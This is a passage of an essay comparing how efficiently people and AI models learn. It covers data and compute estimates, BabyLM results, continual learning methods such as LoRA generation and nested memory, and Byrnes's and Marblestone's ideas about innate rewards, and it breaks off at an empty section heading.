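The premises about recent skills are weaker than they look. Mathematics draws on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and imagining shapes, and teachers have spent centuries finding notation and lessons that suit human learners. Many people also don't learn mathematics reliably. A pupil with 160 hours of lessons a year for 13 years gets about 2,000 hours of teaching, yet plenty of adults can't solve a simple equation. Programming is a better example, because our ancestors didn't need it and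 many people learn the basics in months, from far fewer programs than a model is trained on. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning programming languages but not knowledge of them, and a good way of learning is what Sutskever means by better machine learning.

### Counting words and counting bytes

Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At that rate, a 13-year-old has heard 130 million. Ganguli says a large language model is trained on 10 trillion words, about 77,000 times as many, and calculates that a person would need 240,000 years to read them.

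LeCun counts what comes in through the eyes instead. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and he assumed that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

Ten trillion English words, at six characters each including the space, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received about 19 times as much data as the model. LeCun put the ratio at 50 because he assumed somewhat less text. If each fibre carries only one byte a second, the child has received about twice as much data as the model.

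Both the child's view and the model's text contain a lot of repetition. Suppose compression could shrink the visual signal a hundredfold, as it often does with video, and the text fourfold. The gap then almost disappears:

| What we count | Child aged four | Language model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 million | 10 trillion | Model, by 250,000 times |
| Bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹³ | Child, by 19 times |
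| Bytes after compression | 1.15 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | About equal |

Counting words leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does while people are talking. It also ignores how much more a model learns about subjects such as law and medicine, and about dozens of languages. A 13-year-old knows little of any of this, so part of the model's extra data goes toward extra knowledge.

Counting bytes has the opposite fault, because a child who stares at a wall receives as many bytes as one who watches a parent cook. Children blind from birth learn to talk and reason, so those abilities can't depend on the optic nerve's 10¹⁵ bytes. Ganguli doubts that watching more scenes and objects could explain how people got from Newton's physics to Einstein's in ten generations.

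So the ratio by itself can't support Sutskever's conclusion. He would need to compare learners that have had similar experience, or at least have learned from the same number of words.

### Computation and energy

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to match the brain. He thought that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second were more likely than not enough, given the right software. His estimates from the workings of neurons and synapses ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at his middle figure a brain gets through

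10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second gives lifetime totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025. On these estimates, GPT-4 took about 20 times the brain's middle total of 10²⁴, but only a fifth of the upper one. Grok 4 took about five times the upper total. The estimates are too rough to show that brains use their computation much better than models do.

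But a brain uses that computation on far fewer words. If a person hears 300 million words in thirty years, 10²⁴ operations come to about 3 × 10¹⁵ per word. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations on 10 trillion words uses 2 × 10¹² per word, over a thousand times less. Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, but even if only a twentieth of it did, the brain would still use about 80 times as many operations per word as the model. People may need fewer words partly because their brains do more computation on each one. Sutskever raised the related possibility that human neurons compute more than researchers think, which he said might make human learning harder to reproduce.

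The brain's low energy use comes mainly from its hardware. The gap between a brain and an AI model in training is also smaller in total energy than in power, because a brain runs for much longer. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. Training a model for a hundred days at 20 megawatts uses 48 million, about 9,000 times as much, though a company can then copy the finished model as often as it likes.

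Ganguli suspects that the energy gap between AI and the brain comes from digital computing. A chip uses energy to make every small step fast and reliable, while neurons are slow and synapses often fail. The brain can tolerate this because only the final result has to be good enough. The same learning algorithm would use very different amounts of energy on different hardware, so the gap is poor evidence that AI lacks a principle of learning, although more efficient hardware might make some algorithms practical that aren't today.

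### Models that read as much as a child hears

Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

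In the studies that Bazin and colleagues compared, the best model scored 81% on grammar after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group is right 96% of the time. Models therefore don't need most of the extra words they usually train on, compared with people, to learn ordinary grammar. The best model used a transformer and standard training, except that it learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

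The models did much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the boy who is tired can rest" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the main verb's helper, to the front and leave "is" in place. A learner who moved the first helper would say "is the boy who tired can rest?" Models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, and in one study they failed as badly after 50 million words as after 10 million. Children reach adult-like grammar on about 50 million words.

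Models trained on small amounts of text also lag in broader abilities. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some entrants came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, but all of them fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. No entrant in the 100-million-word contest beat the previous year's winner on the language tests. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives 59.54% as the highest score on that year's 100-million-word leaderboard for EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world where guessing scores 50%.

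A modest amount of text seems to be enough to learn most grammar but not much about the world. A child can learn that cups break by dropping one, but a model can learn this only from its training text. Models trained on modest amounts of text may know little about the world because they lack this kind of experience.

The comparison also favors the models, since they are usually trained on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each conversation once. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results neither prove nor disprove the need for innate knowledge of language. The results don't settle Sutskever's argument either, because the models fall short most clearly in grammar, where evolution might have helped people. The competition doesn't test mathematics or programming, where he thinks evolution couldn't have helped.

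### Recordings from one child

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used training data that was closer to a child's experience. A child had worn a camera on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took 61 hours of the recordings, around 1% of his waking life over that period, and trained a network to match what he saw with what people were saying at that moment.

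The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All its knowledge came from one child's recordings, and the researchers hadn't built in any special method for learning words. It did much worse with pictures of objects it hadn't seen before, and it learned only simple word meanings, not how to hold a conversation.

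The study is good evidence that general methods can learn some first words from a toddler's experience. It doesn't show whether the same network would develop like a child if it had the other 99% of his waking hours. The network could only watch, while the child chose where to look and what to pick up, so it benefited from decisions it hadn't made.

### Using more computation on less text

According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the text available on the web grows by about 3% each year, while the computation that companies use for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Engineers would then want data efficiency for more than saving money, because a company can buy more chips but can't easily buy much more good text.

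The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over a text were nearly as good as new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens and found that, with too many passes, errors on new text rose as the networks fitted their training text too closely. Making the networks larger also stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

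They got further with two old techniques. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which discourages a network from relying on accidental details. Their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. Ensembling trains several networks separately and averages their predictions. Judging by the curve they fitted to their results, three networks together did better than a single network of any size could have. They estimated that with both techniques and unlimited computation, a model could match standard training on 5.17 times as much data. They also trained one small network to copy an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

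In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued the training of an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on 73 billion, a saving in data that they put at 17.5 times. A pupil who read at 100 words a minute for all 2,000 hours of school mathematics would cover 12 million words. The ensemble still used about 250 times as much mathematical text as that, on top of the model's earlier training.

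*NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) claims a larger gain in basic pretraining, where an ensemble with 18 billion weights, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on one billion tokens. The developers measured this themselves, but it is roughly in line with the results of Kim and colleagues.

So known techniques can cut the need for text by a factor of five or ten, at least in small models. That supports the idea that people learn from fewer words partly because their brains do more with each. But a large gap remains, and the same techniques can't close it just by using more computation. In Kim and colleagues' fitted curves, each training recipe's error levels off at a floor that depends on the amount of text, and for a given amount, only a better recipe lowers the floor. Charpentier and colleagues likewise found no strong relationship between computation and scores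 in BabyLM's text-only contests.

A model that runs text through the same layers several times could make better use of extra computation. BabyLM suits experiments with this design because, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, it limits the number of words and passes over the training data but not the number of operations. Of the usual explanations for people's data efficiency, extra computation is the one that could most easily involve an unknown principle, since nobody yet knows how to get better results from a thousand times more computation per word.

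### Evolution as earlier training

Patel asked Sutskever whether pretraining resembles a person's childhood or the billions of years of evolution before it. Sutskever answered that it is meant to serve as both. If so, it is unfair to compare a model's 10 trillion words with only the words a child hears, because evolution had already adapted the child's brain to the world, while the model started with random weights.

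But a child inherits very little information from all that evolution. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, more than 2,000 times the 750 megabytes in the human genome. The genome is too small to hold anything like the store of facts in a pretrained model, but it can hold what Sutskever called "a small amount of the most useful information possible", such as what to pay attention to and which explanations to try first.

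Noam Chomsky proposed something of this kind for language. He argued that the sentences a child hears fit countless possible grammars, and that children settle on the right one because they are born with constraints that rule out most of the others. Such constraints could explain why children learn to form questions from text that isn't enough for the models to learn how. If the constraints are specific to language, engineers could replace them with more text, as they have in practice. If evolution instead tuned a general way of learning, the result could be the sort of principle Sutskever has in mind. Evolution would then explain where people's advantage came from, but not how engineers could reproduce it.

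### Choosing what to learn from

Ganguli puts more weight on how people get their data. Parents and teachers present material in a sensible order, and children experiment and choose what to look at. He points out that no child could learn much from hearing random sentences from the internet and being told the next word each time, which is roughly how language models are pretrained.

A learner who chooses which tests to run can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner wants to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If someone else picks the test temperatures at random, it takes about 2,000 tests to get a solid result and a liquid one that close together. A learner who chooses the temperatures can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with each test, which takes only ten tests. Both learners reason equally well from their results,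 but the second gets more informative ones. Few real subjects let a learner halve the possibilities with every test, but the example shows that even a 200-fold difference in the data needed doesn't require a better learning rule.

Attempts to improve what models learn from have had mixed results. BabyLM entrants who arranged the text from easy to hard did not consistently get better results. Methods that select examples using the model's own predictions have helped more. Speech addressed to children has not been consistently better training material than Wikipedia. In 2025 the organisers let models learn from a larger model's comments on their writing, but concluded that this was still less effective than training on plain text.

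This is weak evidence against Ganguli's explanation, because none of these models could act on the world and observe the results. It does count against simple versions of the explanation, in which choosing the right text to train on would be enough. Learning from chosen examples is also already well known, so the explanation mostly requires scaling up an existing principle. The undiscovered part might be how a child decides what is worth exploring, which may depend on innate rewards.

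### Learning from a few examples

A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours brings sixteen years of experience to the first lesson. A fairer comparison would be between those ten hours and what an already trained model needs to learn a new task. A language model can often do this from a few examples in its context window. By this measure, models sometimes learn as quickly as people, though they don't retain what they learned once the examples leave the context window.

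But a model needs a lot of text to become this kind of fast learner. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test models by showing them a few examples, but found that training on 100 million words was too little for the ability to learn from examples to develop reliably. They cite research in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A 13-year-old has heard the equivalent of about 170 million tokens and can learn a new card game from a short explanation.

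A model that seems to learn a skill from a few examples may also be drawing on thousands of similar ones from pretraining. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers would have to find a skill as new to the model as programming was to human evolution, then count how many examples a person and a model each need to learn it.

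## Learning that continues during use

A person who learns a new task usually retains some of it, because practice changes the brain's connections throughout life. A language model learns nothing lasting from its users, because companies fix its weights before release, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, its software has saved notes in a separate database and copied them into the context window.

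*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for AI agents, describes both kinds of learner with one formula:

(θ, s) + e → (θ′, s′)

Continual learning means lasting learning from new experience during use, without losing earlier knowledge. A brain changes its equivalent of a language model's weights all the time, but a deployed model changes only what it keeps outside its weights, such as notes. Researchers disagree about how much continual learning a system can achieve without changing its weights.

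### Why new lessons erase old ones

Companies have a good reason to keep the weights fixed, since training a network on something new can make it worse at what it has already learned. Suppose an artificial neuron judges whether an animal is a bird from two inputs, wings and feathers, each with a weight of 0.5. A sparrow has both, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, meaning "bird". An engineer then trains the neuron only on bats. A bat has wings but no feathers, so the output is 0.5 when it should be 0. Only the wings weight affects this output, so training lowers that weight to 0. The neuron now gets bats right, but its output for a sparrow has dropped to 0.5, even though the new training included no sparrows.

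Researchers described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. In a large network, most weights contribute to many abilities, so learning something new can damage unrelated knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that if every chat changed a model's weights, malicious users could teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training.

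The neuron can get both animals right with a wings weight of 0 and a feathers weight of 1. Training approaches these weights if bats and sparrows alternate. After a bat has pushed the wings weight down to 0, a sparrow raises both weights by 0.25, and the next bat returns the wings weight to 0 but leaves the feathers weight at 0.75. Each round halves the remaining error, so ten rounds bring both answers to within 0.001. Another common remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. That works well when different tasks rely on different weights, but here it would hold the wings weight near 0.5, so the neuron's answer for bats would stay near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.

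### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People forget too, but gradually, and learning about bats doesn't make anyone doubt that a sparrow is a bird. The usual explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a group of neurons that overlaps little with the groups for other experiences. The cortex changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. During sleep and rest the hippocampus reactivates recent patterns, and this replay lets the cortex absorb them a little at a time, mixed with older material, as in the earlier example of alternating bats and sparrows.

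The effects of damage to the hippocampus fit the theory. In 1953 surgeons removed much of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he kept many from his earlier life. A deployed language model similarly has detailed knowledge up to the end of its training and only notes about anything later. But Molaison could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape he saw in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. A model with fixed weights can't improve even in that way unless its notes help it.

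AI researchers have borrowed the idea of replay. DeepMind's program for Atari games, the deep Q network of 2013, stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, a method its developers later described as biologically inspired. Engineers likewise mix old text with new when they update a language model. The theory's principle was in print thirty years ago, and engineers use part of it, though they still choose the old text, the new text and the proportions themselves.

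### Can a fixed network learn to learn?

Byrnes thinks that notes and longer context windows address the wrong problem. They help a system keep track of information, but he is interested in how a learner builds new knowledge. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

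In 2026 Byrnes argued that a network with fixed weights can't gain this ability through imitation. Suppose a transformer watches a deep Q network learn an Atari game from scratch over a million steps, and learns to predict that network's next move. An engineer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the moves it has seen, but not to keep improving as the deep Q network would. The deep Q network improved by changing its weights a million times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity. He grants that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would succeed, but says that a real transformer can't search so widely.

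In Byrnes's best-known example, engineers train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, because nearly every sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept, such as matrices, rank or eigenvectors, to another. A person would need weeks or months with the same books, after which the sentences would make sense to her because her brain had changed.

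The argument depends on the fact that a transformer produces each new token in one pass through its layers. The first layer works from the tokens themselves, the second can use the first layer's results from every earlier position, the third can use the second's, and so on. Results never move down to lower layers, so when layer 10 processes a sentence, it can't use what layer 50 computed about the previous one. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of reasoning within a pass can therefore be at most about 100 steps long. Adding text to the window doesn't raise this limit, because the extra steps run in parallel.

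Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs 20 of them to work out an unfamiliar concept from its definition. A chain of five such concepts, each defined in terms of the one before, would use all 100 layers, leaving none for answering the question. After the model writes one token, the next pass starts again from the first layer with the same weights.

One reader pointed out that this argument is about transformers rather than imitation, since it would hold whatever method set the weights. A recurrent network, which carries activity forward from step to step, doesn't have this limit. Byrnes accepted that a recurrent network could in principle hold another learner's weights in its activity, but he doesn't believe that training would ever produce one that does.

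### Notes to oneself

The main reply was that a model writes as it reasons. Results from the last layer go into a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass, so a thousand tokens allow a thousand passes in sequence. A model that has partly understood matrices could write down a good explanation, and its early layers could start from that explanation on later passes. The same critic added that a transformer stores its activations for earlier tokens, and that these affect the next pass much as updated weights would. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that ordinary pretraining might not teach it. But reinforcement learning could, by rewarding models for writing explanations that later help them and for noticing when an explanation hasn't worked.

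Byrnes answered that a model's notes are only more text. Textbooks already contain explanations by good teachers, so the notes just make the textbook longer, and he doubted that any textbook could teach eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never met linear algebra. Another reader agreed with him about the stored activations, arguing that the rich ones are in the high layers and only high layers can read them. Only a token gets back to the bottom layer, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while the activity in one layer may consist of thousands of numbers. On whether training could find a learning method, Byrnes observed that even ambitious published searches for new learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of possibilities, far less than the code of such an algorithm contains.

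The limit on depth is real, but Byrnes's conclusion also depends on how much work a good note can save, which he doesn't estimate. If a note written for the model's own use cut the work for each concept from 20 layers to 4, the same 100 layers could handle a chain of 25 concepts instead of 5. A good definition can also make part of the chain unnecessary, as when a teacher explains an eigenvector as an arrow that a certain operation stretches but doesn't turn. A person still has a lasting advantage, because once she has learned what a matrix is, she doesn't have to work it out again for every word she writes. So I expect notes to help a fixed model get some distance into a new subject, then help less and less.

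Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and the closest evidence is limited. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method of choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it went on learning sensibly until round 100. The network did acquire a learning rule by imitation, but that rule requires little more than a running count of wins. According to larger studies, transformers can learn to learn from records of other programs' training. Byrnes distrusts these studies because he has seen no clear case in which the transformer found a better strategy than any in the records.

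Agents that keep notes do learn something. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that chooses its own activities and writes down techniques as it finds them. When the researchers deleted a written technique, Eko lost the skill.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested this kind of learning on professional work. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, and later levels draw on what the agent did in earlier ones. To reach the next level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the levels when it could revise a failed attempt once, and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

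However, these scores are weak evidence about whether the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level would finish 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the tasks, and Opus 5 finished 23%. The levels also get harder, which could hide some improvement. To distinguish learning from fixed ability, someone would have to run the same agents with their notes wiped before each task, as *Continual Learning Exam* suggests.

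### Writing a document into the weights

Other researchers do change the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing this takes by keeping the original weights fixed and adding a correction built from far fewer numbers. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million entries. A LoRA of rank 8 builds its correction by multiplying a table of 1,000 by 8 with one of 8 by 1,000, so training sets only 16,000 numbers.

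Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) at the company Sakana AI removed even that training in *Doc-to-LoRA*. They built a second network that takes in a document and produces a LoRA for it in under a second. They trained this network so that a language model with the LoRA, but without the document, would answer questions as the same model does with the document in its prompt.

In one test, they hid a four-digit number in a long text. The second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet the model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its own context window. On SQuAD, a reading test, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context window. On two of three tests with longer documents, it reached only about half of the score it got with the document in its context window.

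The method also brings back catastrophic forgetting. When Charakorn and colleagues gave it the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in place of the SQuAD passage, the model scored 0.096 on the questions, less than half the 0.201 that the unmodified model scored with that sentence in its window. A slower method, which trains a LoRA on questions about the text, did not cause this drop. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that their network learned to treat every question as being about the document, and think that adding unrelated questions to its training would help.

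Byrnes does not count this as continual learning in his sense, and the design partly supports his view. The second network works from the activations that the document produces in the original, frozen model. If one pass through that model doesn't produce an understanding of a linear algebra textbook, it isn't obvious how the LoRA could contain that understanding.

Later work has scaled up the method without answering this. *Internalizer* (2026) applied it to a model with 284 billion weights, which then predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the LoRA. This result measures recall, and the developers had not yet tried the system on real tasks. A system that learned every day would also accumulate thousands of these corrections, and *Latent Merger* (2026) is an early attempt to combine them. *vSFT* (2026) uses similar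 corrections to let an agent update its weights after a supervisor's spoken or written comments.

### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) changes the design of the network itself. Its model, HOPE, has a series of memory modules that update at different rates, so that the fast ones can take in new material while the slow ones retain the old. Another part of HOPE learns its own update rule. The design clearly draws on neuroscience, although it uses a range of speeds rather than the two in the theory of complementary learning systems.

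HOPE beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading commercial model. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that it was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The same article said Google had not tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings. *VisionHOPE* (2026) later found that the self-modifying part became unstable when applied to images unless the size of its updates was limited.

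*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights, and its results suggest why progress is slow. The researchers first taught the model three unrelated subjects in turn: using tools, answering financial questions and biology. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It improved the financial answers by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. So a model can forget what it has learned even when the learning is stored as text rather than in the weights.

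Self-distillation did best on this test and was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes the original form, in which one copy of the model, the teacher, is given a worked example, and a second copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without the example. The comparison used an earlier version of the model as the teacher, which kept the model's predictions close to those of the earlier version.

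But the same method, self-distillation, failed when facts changed. When the researchers trained the model on monthly revisions to Wikipedia, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled the revisions better but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were noisy. A learner has to keep some beliefs and revise others, and none of the eight methods kept and revised the right ones in every setting.

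Better training material helps with part of this. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a second language model turns new events into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for training. In a test on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, Google's Gemma 3 model answered 79.07% of questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 53.73% with an earlier method. Synapse was less reliable for exact figures such as wind speeds, where looking up the answer still worked better.

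In November 2026 researchers also let a model edit its own weights directly. The best edit raised a 27-billion-weight model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Continual learning requires gains to build on one another, but these did not, because each session started again from the original weights.

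### What people expected of 2026

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. In August Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem would be easier to solve than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

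At the start of December 2026, the published evidence supported Patel. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* tested leading commercial models, all of which had fixed weights, and *Is this machine playing?* still called continual learning a major open challenge. Much of the effort had moved to notes and other stores outside the model, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes. Companies may have better unpublished methods, but no public result shows a large model building up new skills for months without losing old ones.

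The researcher Nathan Lambert predicted instead that scaling alone would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, which has not happened either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a weaker claim, that models could transform the world without continual learning. His claim has held up better, since models with fixed weights took on much longer research tasks during 2026.

### An old principle or a new one

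Published work already describes most of what a continual learner needs: fast and slow storage, replay, and ways to limit changes to old weights. Backpropagation can also build the concepts in Byrnes's example. Ordinary language models learned linear algebra during pretraining, which changed their weights as they processed text about it. If a network with fixed weights can't learn the subject from its context window, that is a reason to let the weights change, but it doesn't by itself show that a new way of changing them is needed.

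Companies run a crude version of the brain's arrangement. A model's notes and context window hold recent experience, and every few months engineers train a successor on selected material, some of it from the previous model's use. One of Byrnes's readers expected that slightly cleverer fine-tuning of this kind would be enough. Byrnes replied to similar proposals that a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. Models have so far learned linear algebra from people who had already worked it out and explained it thousands of times, so what they learn in pretraining doesn't refute his claim.

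The evidence therefore favours a known principle that nobody has made work at scale, although one part may be new, namely how to choose what a model should keep, revise and practise. Engineers currently make these choices, and no published method makes them well across different kinds of change. Google's earlier Titans design stores whatever the model failed to predict, but surprise is an unreliable guide to what is worth remembering. In animals, reward and fear also affect which memories last, so part of the answer may lie outside the memory systems.

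## Innate rewards, flexible prediction and a body

Reward and fear come largely from the parts of the brain beneath the cortex, and Marblestone suspects that these parts hold much of what AI lacks. He told Patel that anyone who trains a network chooses its architecture, learning rule, starting weights and cost function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. AI researchers like simple cost functions, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution gave the brain many complicated ones, which train different areas at different stages of growth.

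This would explain how similar brains learn such different things. He argues in Asterisk that squirrels and people have much the same kind of cortex, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because inborn rewards direct their learning to different things. The rewards also have to come early, because an animal that learned only from whether it survived and reproduced would learn too late. So evolution also made play and exploration rewarding, and these build skills the animal will need later.

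The idea fits the small size of the genome. Patel suggested that a reward rule might take one line of code. A thousand such rules, at 80 characters each, would take 80 kilobytes, about a hundredth of one per cent of the genome's 750 megabytes. The true figure is probably higher, since a rule that rewards looking at faces also needs a circuit that detects faces, but the genome has plenty of room for more.

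Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In a circuit that works without learning, genes must specify which neurons connect to each other, most likely by producing distinct cell types. The cortex can repeat a few types and rely on learning for the rest. But the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, hunger and hormones, and a count of cell types can't show how many help train the cortex.

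Songbirds provide more direct evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it, and this signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird brain therefore computes an elaborate training signal for a particular skill from a memory, without any outside reward. This doesn't show that similar signals explain why people learn mathematics from so few examples.

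Marblestone doesn't claim that AI needs most of these rewards. Babies seem to use eye contact and social drives to learn language, but language models learned it without them. He thinks a very capable AI might need only a few drives, such as curiosity. His hypothesis therefore supports the efficiency claim better than the necessity claim. Cost functions are a known kind of component, and engineers can easily add new ones, but nobody has a list of the ones that evolved in the brain.

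### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Some human desires are hard to explain with inborn rules. Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires, such as the wish for social standing. The cortex learns its concepts during life, so the genome can't specify which neurons will represent a spider, let alone a respected colleague. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes how inborn reactions become attached to learned concepts, with fear of spiders as his simplest example.

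It starts with an inborn detector in the brainstem, which responds when something small and dark scurries into view. The detector picks up only rough shapes and movements, so it also responds to centipedes and may miss a motionless spider. When it responds, the person flinches, and the brain treats the flinch as a punishment.

The brainstem also turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider. Before any learning takes place, this shift replaces whatever she was thinking about with thoughts about the spider. Otherwise, if she had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift, her brain might link the flinch to the singer.

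Meanwhile, a small group of neurons, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* describes its three connections. The "context" consists of many signals from elsewhere in the brain, including the cortex's learned concepts. The "supervisor" signals whether a flinch occurred, and the "output" is the prediction. Context signals that tend to come about 0.3 seconds before a flinch gain influence over the output. If someone has flinched at ten spiders in her kitchen, the concepts "spider" and "kitchen" were both active before each flinch. But she has also been in the kitchen thousands of times without flinching, so only "spider" becomes a strong predictor.

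Now someone tells her that there is a spider on her back. The word activates the concept of a spider in her cortex, the concept activates the predictor, and the predictor's output triggers the flinch. She did not need to hear the word paired with a real spider to learn this response, because her cortex had already linked the word to the animal. The generalisation therefore comes from the cortex, and Byrnes's scheme works only if the cortex is already a powerful learner.

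Marblestone applies the same idea to shame. He would be embarrassed if LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast, though podcasts are too recent to have shaped human evolution. On Byrnes's account, predictors learn from inborn responses to simple signs of friendliness or status, and later respond to learned concepts such as "important scientist".

Experiments support several parts of this account. *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012), a review of research on primates, links this brainstem structure to the detection of snakes and emotional faces. Infant rats still suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex, so some quite complex inborn behaviour does not require the cortex. Studies of brain damage show that learned fear depends on the amygdala. But none of these experiments traces the whole chain from an inborn detector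 to a reaction to a spoken word.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, somewhat less confident about the role of attention, and least confident about how particular social instincts work. He isn't certain that the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus rather than a neighbouring structure, and he doesn't know which chemical signals control attention. In his simplified version, the predictor learns only while a person is attending to what she sees, not while she imagines a spider. That seems too strict, since therapists can reduce some fears by having patients imagine what frightens them.

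A reader of Byrnes's introduction raised another possibility, that predictors start life with some useful connections already in place. Newborn opossums, after less than two weeks in the womb, climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus can produce this behavior on their own, and that the larger scheme would still hold if the reader were right. Such inborn connections would slightly weaken Marblestone's hypothesis, because evolution would then have put knowledge into the learner as well as into its training signals.

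Byrnes's predictor uses ordinary supervised learning, in which the learner finds out what its output should have been. The new part is the arrangement, in which perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors connect inborn reactions to learned concepts. An engineer could build this today but would have to guess which inborn reactions to include.

### Dopamine and the error in expected reward

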